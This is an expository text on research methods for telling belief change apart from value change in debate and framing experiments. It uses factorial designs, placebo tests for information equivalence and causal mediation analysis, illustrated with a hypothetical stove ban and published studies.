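Besides stipulating the facts judges should assume, a researcher can control which arguments they read, by writing some that contain only facts and others that appeal only to values, then assigning them at random. The simplest version has four groups of judges. One reads no argument about the stove ban, one reads evidence that the ban would save lives, one reads an appeal to care more about winter deaths, and one reads both the evidence and the appeal. Judges don't have to report probabilities or utilities. However, an argument written to change only values may also change beliefs, and researchers can't detect this from the verdicts alone.

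### Reading the four groups

Suppose average support for the ban comes out like this:

| | No value appeal | Value appeal | Effect of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Facts | +5 | +18 | 13 |
| Effect of the facts | 15 | 18 | |

The main effect of the facts is the average of their effects with and without the appeal, (15 + 18) / 2 = 16.5 points. The main effect of the appeal is (10 + 13) / 2 = 11.5 points. The interaction is the amount by which one message changes the effect of the other, 18 − 15 = 13 − 10 = 3 points. The two main effects add up to the full 28 points because averaging splits the interaction equally between them, as Kitagawa's method splits the joint term.

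The regression coefficients depend on how the researcher codes the messages. If each message is coded 0 for absent and 1 for present, and the model includes the interaction, the coefficients are 15 for the facts, 10 for the appeal and 3 for the interaction. The 15 is the effect of the facts on people who read no appeal, but papers sometimes wrongly report it as the main effect. Coding absent as −½ and present as +½ gives the main effects, 16.5 and 11.5.

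An interaction is also much harder to detect than a main effect. With 200 judges in each group and a standard deviation of 40 points, each main effect has a standard error of 2.8, so both effects in the table would be clear. The interaction has a standard error of 5.7, so a true interaction of 3 points would usually go undetected. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 5,600 judges per group. Asking for a verdict before the argument as well, and analysing the change, greatly reduces the number needed. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, 1,400 judges per group is enough, though that is still more than most debate studies could recruit.

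The expected-utility sum already predicts a positive interaction here, because both texts concern the same outcome, so finding one doesn't mean that the texts reinforced each other psychologically. If the factual text had been about heating costs and the appeal about deaths, the sum would predict no interaction.

Differences in length and writing quality can distort the comparison. A group that reads both arguments reads for longer than a group that reads one, so every judge should get two passages of equal length, with neutral filler in place of any missing argument. If a researcher writes only one factual text and one appeal to values, any difference in their effects may arise because one is better written. To generalise about factual arguments, the researcher needs perhaps a dozen texts of each kind, by several writers, and has to include the variation between texts in the uncertainty.

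In *Message or Messenger?*, Levine and Stephenson (2006) ran a two-by-two experiment with students at two Canadian universities and one American one. The students read one statement on cutting government spending and another on stem-cell research. Each statement gave either an ethical or a material argument and came from either a religious or a political leader. After giving an opinion, the students rated how important four considerations were to them and how likely four consequences were, so the experiment measured something like weight separately from something like belief.

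On spending cuts, the leader, the type of case and the interaction between them all affected American opinions, but only the leader affected Canadian ones. On stem cells, the type of case affected only Canadian Catholics' opinions. Levine and Stephenson also found scattered effects on the importance and likelihood ratings. These deserve little weight because testing three effects on eight ratings, across two issues and two countries, makes 96 tests, and about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Because every student read an argument, the experiment can show that ethical and material cases had different effects, but not which of them changed anyone's mind.

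### One table, two kinds of judge

Because lots decided who read what, the researcher can be confident that the appeal caused the 10-point rise among judges who saw no facts. It is tempting to go further and call those 10 points a change of values, since the text was about values. The same table could come from judges whose values never moved:

| Group | Probability of fewer winter deaths | Utility of fewer winter deaths | Support |
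|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | +50 | −10 |
| Facts only | 0.70 | +50 | +5 |
| Appeal only | 0.60 | +50 | 0 |
| Both | 0.96 | +50 | +18 |

(Unaffordable heating stays at a probability of 0.6 and a utility of −50 throughout.)

A value argument is quite likely to change factual beliefs to some degree. A writer who spends a page urging readers to care about people who die from smoke also implies, without giving a number, that there are enough of them to write about. Readers assume that writers choose their subjects for a reason, so a judge who had never connected stoves with deaths may come away thinking the connection is well established.

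Factual texts can do the reverse. Suppose the evidence on smoke mentions that most of the dead are infants. Some judges will then rate preventing 50 to 100 deaths higher, and a rise in that utility from +50 to +87.5 would by itself lift support from −10 to +5. Whether this is a change of values depends on the judge. Someone who always cared more about infants has only learned who dies, and would answer a value item that says "infants" instead of "residents" the same way before and after the text. Another judge may never have thought about infants and smoke, and may start to care because of the text. As with stipulated facts, figures about deaths can also lead judges to give deaths more weight even if the figures don't surprise them.

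So the two-by-two design identifies the effect of a kind of message. A city deciding whether to let debaters make moral appeals can use it to learn how those appeals affect verdicts. But a city that wants to protect the judge's values has to know whether the messages changed those values or only the judge's factual beliefs. Banning moral appeals would protect the judge's values poorly if factual texts were also changing them.

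### Information equivalence

Political scientists face the same difficulty when they describe imaginary situations to people and change one detail. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call the necessary assumption "information equivalence", which means that two versions of a text leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the feature the researcher meant to change. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the groups of readers alike but doesn't stop the texts from giving them different beliefs about other things.

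Let Z be the version of the text, D the belief the researcher wants to change, B the judge's other beliefs and Y the verdict. The difference in Y between the two versions measures the effect of D only if Z affects Y through D alone. Economists who use instrumental variables call this condition the exclusion restriction. If Z also changes B, the difference in verdicts may be unrelated to the effect of D and could even have the opposite sign. For a value appeal, D is how much the judge cares about winter deaths and B is everything the judge believes about the city.

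If the assumption holds, readers of the two versions should give the same answers about B. Dafoe and colleagues call checks of this prediction placebo tests. They ran them on a version of the Tomz and Weeks experiment about attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons. In July 2015 they recruited 3,080 Americans through Amazon's online labour market. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not.

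In the version with the least detail, describing the country as a democracy changed readers' beliefs about all ten of the other features that Dafoe and colleagues asked about. Readers of the "democracy" version were more likely to think the country was rich, largely white and Christian, and allied with the United States, and less likely to think it had large oil reserves. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that readers wouldn't treat these features as results of democracy. The pattern suggests that readers inferred the other features roughly as a Bayesian would, since real democracies tend to be richer and friendlier to the United States. Any lower support for an attack could therefore come from a reluctance to bomb democracies or from a reluctance to bomb rich allies.

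Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Some readers saw a note saying that the situation was general and not about a particular country in the news, which made almost no difference. Others read extra details about the country's alliances, trade and military strength. This reduced the differences in beliefs about those and closely related matters, but left beliefs about the country's religion, race, region, wealth and oil as unbalanced as before.

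The most effective remedy was to give the country's form of government an accidental cause. Readers learned that an officer had shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one story the president died and the army seized power, and in the other he survived and the country remained a democracy. Because chance decided the outcome, it gave readers little information about the country's wealth or religion, and most of the differences in background beliefs shrank sharply. Readers were still less willing to attack the democracy, and the effect was slightly larger than in the other versions of the experiment, which is reassuring about the original finding.

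Accidents have their own drawbacks, since readers may feel sympathy for a president who survives a bullet, whatever they think of his government. To test this, Dafoe and colleagues wrote another version in which the target was a dictator and his death brought democracy, and they got a similar result. Telling readers that a lottery decided the outcome can also fail to convince them. In an experiment on subsidised childcare, some people read that their imaginary employer gave out places by lottery and that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still held somewhat different beliefs about the employer, perhaps because winning suggested that there were many places.

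Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of separating beliefs from values. The political scientist Christopher DeSante had asked why Americans support welfare less for an applicant with a typically Black name such as Latoya than for one called Emily. Dislike would be a matter of values, while an assumption that Latoya works less hard would be a belief, however prejudiced. DeSante gave readers an assessment of each applicant's quality as a worker, hoping that any remaining discrimination would be due to dislike. When Dafoe and colleagues repeated this, the assessment evened out most beliefs about the applicants, including their work experience and criminal records. But readers still made different guesses about whether each applicant grew up poor and would soon have another child. The remaining discrimination was therefore a mixture of dislike and the beliefs that the assessment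 hadn't evened out.

Acharya and colleagues state facts to some participants for a related reason. Their method relies on the same kind of assumption, that the stated fact changes only the belief it is about.

### Checking the stove arguments

A debate study is easier in one respect than the study of democracies, because a pure appeal to values shouldn't change any belief about the city, so every factual question can serve as a placebo test. After the appeal, the researcher can ask judges how likely the ban is to prevent deaths, how likely heating is to become unaffordable, whether smoke has got worse in recent years and whether other cities have passed similar bans, then compare their answers with those of judges who read only filler. The value items can serve as placebo tests for the factual text, which shouldn't change how judges rate deaths and heating bills.

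Choosing placebo questions for the factual text takes more care. Someone who learns that smoke kills will reasonably expect it to put people in hospital too, so a shift in beliefs about hospital admissions isn't a fault in the text. If the text never mentions cost, a better question is whether the ban would make heating more expensive, because the verdict depends on that belief. Dafoe and colleagues recommend several placebo questions, since few beliefs will be likely to shift, relevant to the verdict and neither stated nor implied by the text.

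Suppose the judges who read only the appeal give fewer deaths an average probability of 0.46, compared with 0.40 among judges who read only filler. At the old utility of +50, this difference accounts for 3 of the appeal's 10 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference in averages between two groups of 200 has a standard error of 0.025, so a difference of 0.06 would be detectable. A difference of 0.03 probably wouldn't be, and the researcher might then wrongly conclude that the appeal had no factual content. It is better to report the largest difference consistent with the data. Even if the observed difference were exactly zero, the true one could still be about 0.05 either way, or 2.5 points of support.

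The remedies carry over with some changes. A line saying "this text makes no claim about how many people die" corresponds to the note that the country was imaginary, and will probably help as little. Giving every group the same estimate of deaths should keep beliefs about deaths equal across groups, but judges may then form different beliefs about something else. Dafoe and colleagues warn that fixing one belief can make another less balanced. If they had set the nuclear scenario in the Middle East, for example, readers would have relied more on democracy as a clue to religion, because the two are more closely linked there. In the stove case, a judge who reads a passionate appeal about deaths together with a modest official estimate may conclude that the officials are hiding something.

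Researchers can create an equivalent of the accidental cause by telling judges, truthfully, that a random draw decided which theme each writer had to cover. Judges then can't infer from the choice of theme how serious the problem is. They may still infer it from the content, since a moving story about one man's death from smoke shows that smoke can kill. Appeals based on principles, or on an imaginary town whose facts the text gives in full, avoid more of these inferences than appeals based on victims, but are probably less persuasive. Researchers have to weigh that loss, because they can learn little about real debates from an appeal so stripped of facts that no real debater would use it.

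### Framing studies that measured both routes

Political scientists have long had a version of this argument about framing, the practice of presenting an issue by emphasising one aspect of it. The experiments on free speech and public safety at a hate group's rally belong to this line of work. Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and others held that a frame mainly changes which considerations seem important, whereas ordinary persuasion changes what people believe. In 1999 Nelson and Oxley asked people both what they believed and how important those beliefs were to them. They and their colleagues found evidence that frames change the importance people give to considerations, on issues from civil liberties to doctor-assisted suicide, but they did not rule out that frames also change beliefs.

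Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, objected that some researchers had begun to settle by definition how framing works, reserving the word "framing" for cases in which the importance people give a consideration changes. A single news story about a rally may lead one reader to give more weight to public order and give another the idea, for the first time, that rallies can be dangerous.

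To test this, Slothuus recruited 408 students at Danish folk high schools (residential colleges that give no degree) in the spring of 2004. Most answered a questionnaire and returned 5 to 14 days later to read a newspaper article, and 328 people took part in that second session. Two groups read about a government plan to cut welfare benefits after six months. One group's article was headlined "More people to be forced into jobs" and quoted the employment minister. The other group's was headlined "New bill creates more poverty" and quoted the head of an association of social service managers. Both articles gave the same figures for how much families and single people could lose. A control group read about terrorism.

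The frames clearly worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the cuts averaged 0.55 after the jobs article, 0.36 after the poverty article and 0.44 in the control group. Slothuus then compared the two framed groups on both routes:

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Jobs article | Poverty article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the cuts | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Importance: there should be an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
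| Importance: nobody should be poor | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Importance: benefits should not cost too much | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Belief: people are on welfare through their own fault | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Belief: people are on welfare because of circumstances | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Both routes therefore seem to have been at work. When Slothuus controlled for these ratings, the effect of the frame on support fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but this drop is weaker evidence than the table because only the articles were randomly assigned.

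It is less clear that the table separates values from beliefs. The importance ratings have the usual problem of rising when beliefs change, for instance if readers come to think that many people avoid work. The belief ratings also depend on values. One explanation offered to the students was that people are on welfare because they "lack proper moral standards", which condemns those people as much as it describes them.

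The two articles also differed in their factual claims, not only in emphasis. The minister claimed that some people flatly refuse to take a job, and the social services manager claimed that most welfare recipients want to work but have skills no employer needs. These are rival explanations of why people are unemployed, so we should expect the articles to leave readers with different beliefs about the causes. A fairer test of emphasis alone would have put both claims in both articles and varied only the headline and the order.

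Slothuus also expected the route to differ between readers. He sorted the students by political awareness, measured by how many of six questions about politics they answered correctly. The article changed the views of the moderately aware most, by 0.31, apparently through both importance and belief. Among the most aware, the effect was 0.16 and came through importance alone, which fits the idea that well-informed people have heard the claims before but can still change their priorities. Among the least aware, it was 0.11 and not significant. The effect was 0.20, through both routes, among students with weak views for or against economic equality. Among those with strong views, it was 0.10 and not significant.

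These comparisons rest on small groups, with 49 students in the least aware group and 67 with strong values. Judging from the precision of the overall result, the gap between 0.20 and 0.10 is about one standard error, and the gap between 0.31 and 0.11 is less than two. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the effects hardly differ, and Slothuus used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The theory is sensible, but the data are compatible with frames working much the same way on everyone.

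Another limitation is that Slothuus asked for the importance and belief ratings only after people had read the article, to avoid giving away the study's purpose. He could estimate the average effect on each rating by comparing groups, but he could not tell which individuals had changed. Researchers running a debate study need ratings from both before and after the debate, because they want to know whether a particular judge changed sides because of values.

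### When beliefs move and the verdict doesn't

In other experiments, researchers give people only facts and then measure whether their opinions change. During the 2016 American election campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood showed people journalists' corrections of misleading claims by Donald Trump. They reported in 2020 that the corrections made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of him.

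Learning that a candidate got one thing wrong is not much of a reason to abandon him, particularly for a supporter who already assumed that politicians exaggerate. This may explain results like this one, which many people read as proof that voters decide on the basis of loyalty or values and give facts little weight. Some evidence for this explanation comes from a later experiment mentioned in *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change* (Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues, 2023). Support for both Trump and Bernie Sanders fell when people learned that the candidate had made four times as many false statements as true ones.

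Vlasceanu and colleagues ran two experiments, with 576 people in all, to test whether people act on a changed belief. In the first, 183 people rated the accuracy of sixteen health statements, such as the true claim that an untreated wandering eye can permanently reduce a child's vision. Each person also divided $100 of the researchers' money among sixteen campaigns, one to raise awareness of each statement. After the researchers told them what studies showed about every statement, the participants rated the statements and divided the money again.

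When a person's belief in a statement rose by 10 points on the 100-point scale, they gave about 80 cents more to its campaign. The campaigns were invented, as participants learned at the end, and giving cost them nothing. In the second experiment, 393 people rated eight political statements and divided $10, and they could keep any part of it. Donations still rose with belief, by about 10 cents for every 10 points, which is a similar share of the available money to that in the first experiment.

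These results show less about cause than the title suggests. Every participant saw evidence on every statement, so there was no control group to measure how much donations would have changed just from being asked twice. The link between changed beliefs and changed donations is a correlation between two of the participants' own responses. Donations were also likely to follow beliefs because hardly anyone wants to pay for a campaign to spread a claim they have just learned is false. A vote on the stove ban doesn't depend so directly on a single belief.

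When Vlasceanu and colleagues split the political results by party, donations followed beliefs only among Democrats, and only on topics that Democrats care about, such as children who witness shootings. The expected-utility sum would predict part of this, since Democrats may care little about the outcomes in Republican topics. But it would also predict that Republicans' donations follow their beliefs on Republican topics, and the researchers found no such effect. Only 137 of the participants were Republicans, each rating four such statements, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The paper's interaction test compares the two kinds of topic among Democrats and doesn't compare Democrats with Republicans. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, ask others to repeat it, and suggest that the study's timing, days before a Democratic president's inauguration, may have contributed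 to the result.

The economist Stefanie Stantcheva's *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021) comes closest to a two-by-two design with information on both sides. In large online surveys, she showed Americans either a video on who gains and who loses from progressive taxes, a video on how taxes affect the economy (for example, by changing people's incentives to work), a video covering both topics, or no video. The video on gains and losses and the combined video both raised support for progressive taxes, while the video on the economy did little by itself. In her surveys, people's views on taxes were also more closely connected with their views on fairness and the government than with their beliefs about economic costs.

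These results don't show that people's views on tax come from their values and that economic facts don't matter to them. The video about gains and losses also contained a lot of information. If it changed opinions by telling people who would benefit, it did so by changing their beliefs, and their concern for those who benefit may have stayed the same. The other video may have had little effect because viewers had heard its points before, or because it gave them reasons on both sides.

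In general, a factual argument can fail to move a verdict for several reasons, only some of which have to do with values. Here are four ways in which the stove judge might read a factual text and remain at −10:

| What happened | Fewer winter deaths | Unaffordable heating | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about soot on buildings, which the judge doesn't care about | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.6 × −50 = −30 | −10 |
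| The text is about deaths, but the judge doesn't trust it | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.6 × −50 = −30 | −10 |
| The judge believes it, but infers that the ban must be very strict | 0.7 × 50 = 35 | 0.9 × −50 = −45 | −10 |
| The judge believes it, but now cares less about these deaths | 0.7 × 28.6 = 20 | 0.6 × −50 = −30 | −10 |

Distrust is the easiest of these to catch, because the probability of fewer deaths won't have moved. Druckman (2001) found that a speaker's credibility limits how far a frame can change opinions. Levine and Stephenson recount that in his experiments, arguments worked better when they came from Colin Powell than from the talk-show host Jerry Springer, and that this difference was larger for material arguments than for ethical ones. If that holds more widely, distrust will weaken a debater's factual arguments more than their appeals to values. Comparing the two kinds of message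 would then make values look more powerful than they are, because the judges didn't believe the speaker.

Offsetting beliefs are harder to detect. In the table's third row, the judge has accepted the fact, the fact matters to the verdict, and beliefs alone explain why the verdict didn't change. A researcher who measured only the belief about deaths would see that belief change a lot without changing the verdict, and would wrongly attribute this to values. The placebo questions help if one of them is about heating.

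A change in the verdict can also be too small to detect. If the text raises the probability of fewer deaths by only 0.05, the judge's support should rise by 2.5 points. But with 200 judges in each group and a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 4 points. A yes-or-no verdict is even less sensitive, since a judge whose support goes from −10 to −1 still votes no.

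The researcher can also check whether support rises in proportion to the utilities that judges gave beforehand. If the text raises each judge's probability of fewer deaths by 0.3, a judge who rated that outcome at +80 should gain 24 points of support, and one who rated it at +10 should gain 3. If support rises in roughly that proportion, judges are using the fact as the sum assumes, and a small average effect only means that few of them care much about smoke deaths. If support doesn't rise even among those at +80, although they believe the fact and their other beliefs haven't changed, they are probably following a rule or have revised what they care about. This comparison is weaker evidence than one between randomised groups, because the people who care most about smoke deaths may also have read most about them.

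## Mediation analysis and its assumptions

A researcher who randomises which judges hear a debate can measure their beliefs, values and verdicts afterward, and try to estimate how much of the debate's effect on verdicts passed through beliefs and how much through values. This is called mediation analysis, and the beliefs and values that may carry part of the effect are called mediators. The calculation takes only a few regressions, but the results are hard to trust because the researcher randomised only the debate, not the beliefs and values.

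### Direct and indirect effects

Let T be 1 for a judge who hears the debate and 0 for one who doesn't. Write M(t) for the belief the judge would hold in each case, and Y(t, m) for the verdict the judge would give under treatment t while holding belief m. The debate's total effect on the judge is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, divide it in two, using definitions from earlier work by epidemiologists and statisticians:

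- The indirect effect is δ(t) = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)). The belief changes as the debate would change it, while the treatment stays the same.
- The direct effect is ζ(t) = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)). The debate does everything it would normally do except change the belief.

In the stove example, the mediator is the judge's probability of fewer winter deaths. Without the debate, the probability is 0.4 and the verdict is −10. With the debate, it is 0.7 and the verdict is +18. A judge who skipped the debate but put the probability at 0.7 would give a verdict of +5, and one who heard the debate but still put it at 0.4 would give 0. The indirect effect is 15 points without the debate and 18 with it, and the direct effect is 10 points at the old belief and 13 at the new one. The total effect of 28 points is either 15 + 13 or 18 + 10, depending on whether the joint term of 3 points is counted in the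 direct or the indirect effect. Because the only mediator here is a belief, the direct effect includes the change in values.

Nobody can observe the verdicts of +5 and 0, since no judge can hear the debate and also hold the belief of someone who didn't. To give a conditional verdict, a judge imagines being in that position. In mediation analysis, the researcher instead looks at other judges who heard the debate but still ended up with a belief of 0.4, and assumes that their verdicts show what the first judge's would have been.

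### Two paths in a linear model

To study beliefs and values together, the researcher needs two mediators. Let B be the probability of fewer deaths as a percentage, V the utility of fewer deaths, and Y support for the ban. The usual linear model has three equations:

B = a₀ + aT + error

V = c₀ + cT + error

Y = k + dT + gB + hV + error

The debate raises B by an average of a points, and each point of B adds g points of support, so the effect through belief is a × g. The effect through values is c × h. The rest of the debate's effect on the verdict, d, comes through other routes, such as a cue about who supports the ban or an outcome that the questionnaire left out.

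Suppose a debate raises the average probability from 40% to 50% and the average utility from 50 to 57.5. If each percentage point of probability adds 0.5 points of support and each point of utility adds 0.4, the belief path accounts for 10 × 0.5 = 5 points of added support and the value path for 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.

The expected-utility sum would also include a joint term of 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75 points, which these equations leave out. If judges follow the sum, the regression will split the joint term about equally between the two paths, as long as the two groups are the same size and their answers vary by similar amounts.

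The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularized this kind of analysis in 1986. They advised researchers to look for mediation only if the treatment affected the outcome overall. Imai and colleagues show that this step is unnecessary, because two effects can cancel each other out. This happened with the judge who believed a text about smoke deaths but came to care less about the deaths.

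### Why randomising the debate doesn't randomise the beliefs

The regression estimates describe causes only under an assumption that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", the vertical bar means "among people with the same", and X stands for characteristics that the researcher measured before the debate. The first line means that among judges with the same X, hearing the debate is unrelated to the beliefs and verdicts they would have had with or without it, which drawing lots guarantees.

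The second line is the assumption that, among judges with the same characteristics and treatment, beliefs are distributed as if they had also been assigned at random. This means that the belief a judge ends up with is unrelated to the verdict that judge would give if they held any particular belief.

Without that second lottery, the analysis can go badly wrong. Suppose half the judges are committed environmentalists, who think smoke more dangerous than other people do and also like bans for unrelated reasons. Beliefs about smoke affect nobody's verdict. The debate raises everyone's probability by 10 points, but it raises support by 10 points only because judges come to care more about clean air:

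| | Probability, no debate | Support, no debate | Probability, debate | Support, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists | 60% | +10 | 70% | +20 |
| Others | 40% | −10 | 50% | 0 |

In all four cells, support equals the probability minus 50. A regression of support on the debate and the belief will therefore give the belief a coefficient of 1 and the debate a coefficient of 0, so the researcher will attribute all 10 points to beliefs, which contributed none. This error occurs even though the lottery for the debate worked perfectly, because the regression also compares environmentalists with everyone else.

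The researcher could avoid this mistake by measuring environmental commitment before the debate and including it in X. But judges also differ in whether they have asthma, trust officials or live next to a smoky chimney, and any of these could affect both belief and verdict. This is why Acharya and colleagues object to asking participants what they inferred from a text. The answers are observational data, so using them to explain an effect gives up the protection that random assignment provided.

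Researchers usually defend the second line with background knowledge, because the data from an ordinary experiment can't test it. In *Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models*, Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2024) propose a test that needs extra variables, called instruments, that shift the treatment or the mediator. In a debate study, the instrument for the belief could be a fact sheet on smoke that the researcher gives to a random half of the judges.

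Some judges reach a 70% belief without the fact sheet, and others reach it only after reading the sheet. The first group was probably readier to think badly of smoke. If that readiness also affects verdicts, the two groups will give different verdicts despite holding the same belief. If their verdicts are the same, this suggests that the fact sheet works only through the belief and that no hidden trait affects both belief and verdict.

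In simulations, Huber and colleagues' test worked well with several thousand observations or more, which few debate studies will have. It also assumes that separate influences don't exactly cancel out. Even when the test detects no problem, dividing an effect into the direct and indirect parts defined above requires somewhat stronger conditions than the test checks.

### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

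Since sequential ignorability may be false, Imai and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis that shows how far it can fail before the conclusion changes. In the version with one mediator, ρ is the correlation across judges between the error in the belief equation and the error in the verdict equation. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero, but a trait like environmentalism, which raises both belief and support, makes it positive.

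The researcher can't estimate ρ but can calculate what the indirect effect would be for any value of it:

δ = a × (s_Y / s_B) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

Here a is the debate's effect on belief, s_Y and s_B are the standard deviations of verdict and belief within each group, and r is the correlation between belief and verdict within each group. The data supply all four. If a is 10, the standard deviations are equal and r is 0.5, the results are:

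| Assumed ρ | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect through belief | 6.8 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.5 |

The usual estimate of 5 assumes that the hidden correlation, ρ, is 0. The effect disappears when ρ equals r, the correlation that the researcher observes, which is 0.5 here. One way to judge whether a ρ of 0.5 is plausible is to suppose that a single trait produces it, in which case ρ is the product of the trait's correlations with the two errors. A trait that correlates at 0.45 with both gives a ρ of about 0.2 and reduces the estimate to 3.2. Eliminating the effect would take correlations of about 0.7 with both.

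Imai and colleagues applied the method to one of the framing experiments that Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley published in 1997. In it, 136 students watched local news that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order version raised the importance students gave to public order by 0.67 points and lowered their tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Under sequential ignorability, the estimated effect on tolerance through the importance of public order was −0.51 points, almost all of the total effect.

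The 95% confidence interval for that indirect effect runs from −0.97 to −0.05, while the interval for the total effect runs from −1.21 to 0.13. The data are compatible with the frame having no overall effect, yet they seem to show clearly that it worked through importance. The indirect effect looks more certain than the total effect only because its estimate relies on an extra assumption.

In the sensitivity analysis, the indirect effect stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68. The most obvious hidden trait is conservatism, which tends to make people more concerned about order and, in some cases, more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect more negative than the estimate. Imai and colleagues conclude that the original finding is fairly robust.

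This reassurance is limited because the analysis covers only hidden traits that existed before the treatment, and it can't tell which answer came first. The threshold is so far from zero because students' answers about order were closely correlated with their tolerance of the Klan. We would see the same correlation if students first decided that they disliked the rally and then said that public order mattered to them. Imai and colleagues mention that another psychologist might put the two in that order.

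### When beliefs and values change each other

In a debate study, the traits judges bring with them are only one source of confounding. Judges' values can change their beliefs, as the experiment by Barron and colleagues suggests, and the reverse can also happen, so each mediator can confound the other. Values affect both the belief and the verdict, but the debate also affects values, so the researcher can't treat them as a background characteristic.

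Sequential ignorability assumes that there are no confounders of this kind, even measured ones. The epidemiologist James Robins showed that adjusting for them is enough under the additional condition that the debate's direct effect is the same whatever the judge believes. The stove judge doesn't meet this condition, because the debate adds 10 points at the old belief and 13 at the new one.

Even if the condition holds, the estimates leave a question open. Suppose a debate raises the average probability of fewer deaths by 5 percentage points and the average utility by 10 points, and that these are worth 0.5 and 0.4 points of support each, as before. The two-path model credits beliefs with 2.5 points and values with 4. Among judges in the same group, a difference of one point in either mediator goes with an average difference of half a point in the other. Two quite different accounts fit these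 numbers exactly:

| | Values changed first | Beliefs changed first |
|---|---|---|
| What the debate changed by itself | Utility +10 | Probability +5, utility +7.5 |
| What followed from those changes | Probability +5 | Utility +2.5 |
| Support due to changes that began with values | 6.5 | 3 |
| Support due to changes that began with beliefs | 0 | 3.5 |

In the first account, the debaters informed nobody, and judges became surer about smoke only because they had come to care about it. In the second, more than half of the gain in support began with a change of belief. The two-path model gives 2.5 and 4 in both cases because it measures only how much each mediator changed the verdict. Asking judges about their beliefs and values after each speech would give some evidence about which changed first, but it would interrupt the debate, and judges might try to stay consistent with their earlier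 answers.

Online retailers have a similar problem. Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, analysed experiments at Etsy, a marketplace where better recommendations can raise clicks on the recommended items but reduce search use. The site has hundreds of pages, and a change to one may affect how people use many others, which also affect each other. Yin and Hong therefore define the indirect effect through search to include any change in search that other pages caused. They prove that two regressions can estimate this effect if a modified version of sequential ignorability holds and every relationship is linear, including those involving unmeasured pages.

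In the stove debate, their definition would count all 2.5 points as an effect through belief, even if a change of values had produced the new belief. The definition makes sense for Etsy, which wants to know how much a fall in searches reduces sales, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the debaters informed the judge.

Researchers can avoid the question of order by treating belief and value as a single combined mediator. The joint indirect effect is 6.5 points in both accounts. Estimating it still requires assuming that no hidden trait affects both the pair and the verdict, but it doesn't matter how belief and value influence each other. In the Danish welfare experiment, the frame's effect dropped when Slothuus controlled for importance and belief ratings together, and that drop is an estimate of the joint effect. The joint effect shows how much of the change in verdict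 the measured beliefs and values can together explain. If it is small, judges were probably responding to something the researcher didn't ask about.

Estimating the debate's effect on each mediator, here 5 and 10 points, requires no special assumption because the researcher assigned the debate at random. These effects show that judges' beliefs and values changed, but not that either change affected the verdict.

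### What noisy answers do to the estimates

Imprecise answers distort how the estimated effect is divided between beliefs and values, even when every causal assumption holds. In this invented case, as in the first linear example, the debate raises the probability by 10 points and the utility by 7.5. It works only through these two paths, so the true indirect effects are 5 points through belief and 3 through value, and the true direct effect is zero.

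Suppose the belief items have a reliability of 0.8 within each treatment group and the value items 0.5. Then real differences between judges in the same group account for 80% of the variation in their belief answers, but only half of the variation in their value answers. The rest is noise.

The noise is the same on average in both groups, so it doesn't bias the debate's estimated average effect on either mediator. But it weakens the estimated link between each mediator and the verdict. If the two mediators are otherwise unrelated, the belief coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the value coefficient from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The estimated indirect effects are then 10 × 0.4 = 4 and 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. The total effect is still 8, so the remaining 2.5 points appear as a direct effect, although the true direct effect is zero.

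The last column below shows what happens if judges' real beliefs and values are instead correlated at 0.8 within each group and vary by the same amount:

| | True effect | Estimate if mediators are unrelated | Estimate if they correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through belief | 5 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Through value | 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Direct | 0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

When the mediators are correlated, the belief answers also serve as a rough measure of the judge's values and pick up some of the effect that the poor value items miss, so the belief path looks stronger than it is. In both cases the researcher underestimates the role of values relative to beliefs and overstates how informative the debaters were. This error is likely because many judges make up their utilities on the spot and will answer value items less consistently than factual ones.

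Better measurement helps a good deal. If a single value item has a reliability of 0.5, averaging two equally good items raises the reliability to about 0.67, and averaging four raises it to 0.8. If the mediators are uncorrelated, the researcher can also divide each mediator's coefficient by the reliability of its measure, which recovers the true effects if the reliability figure is right.

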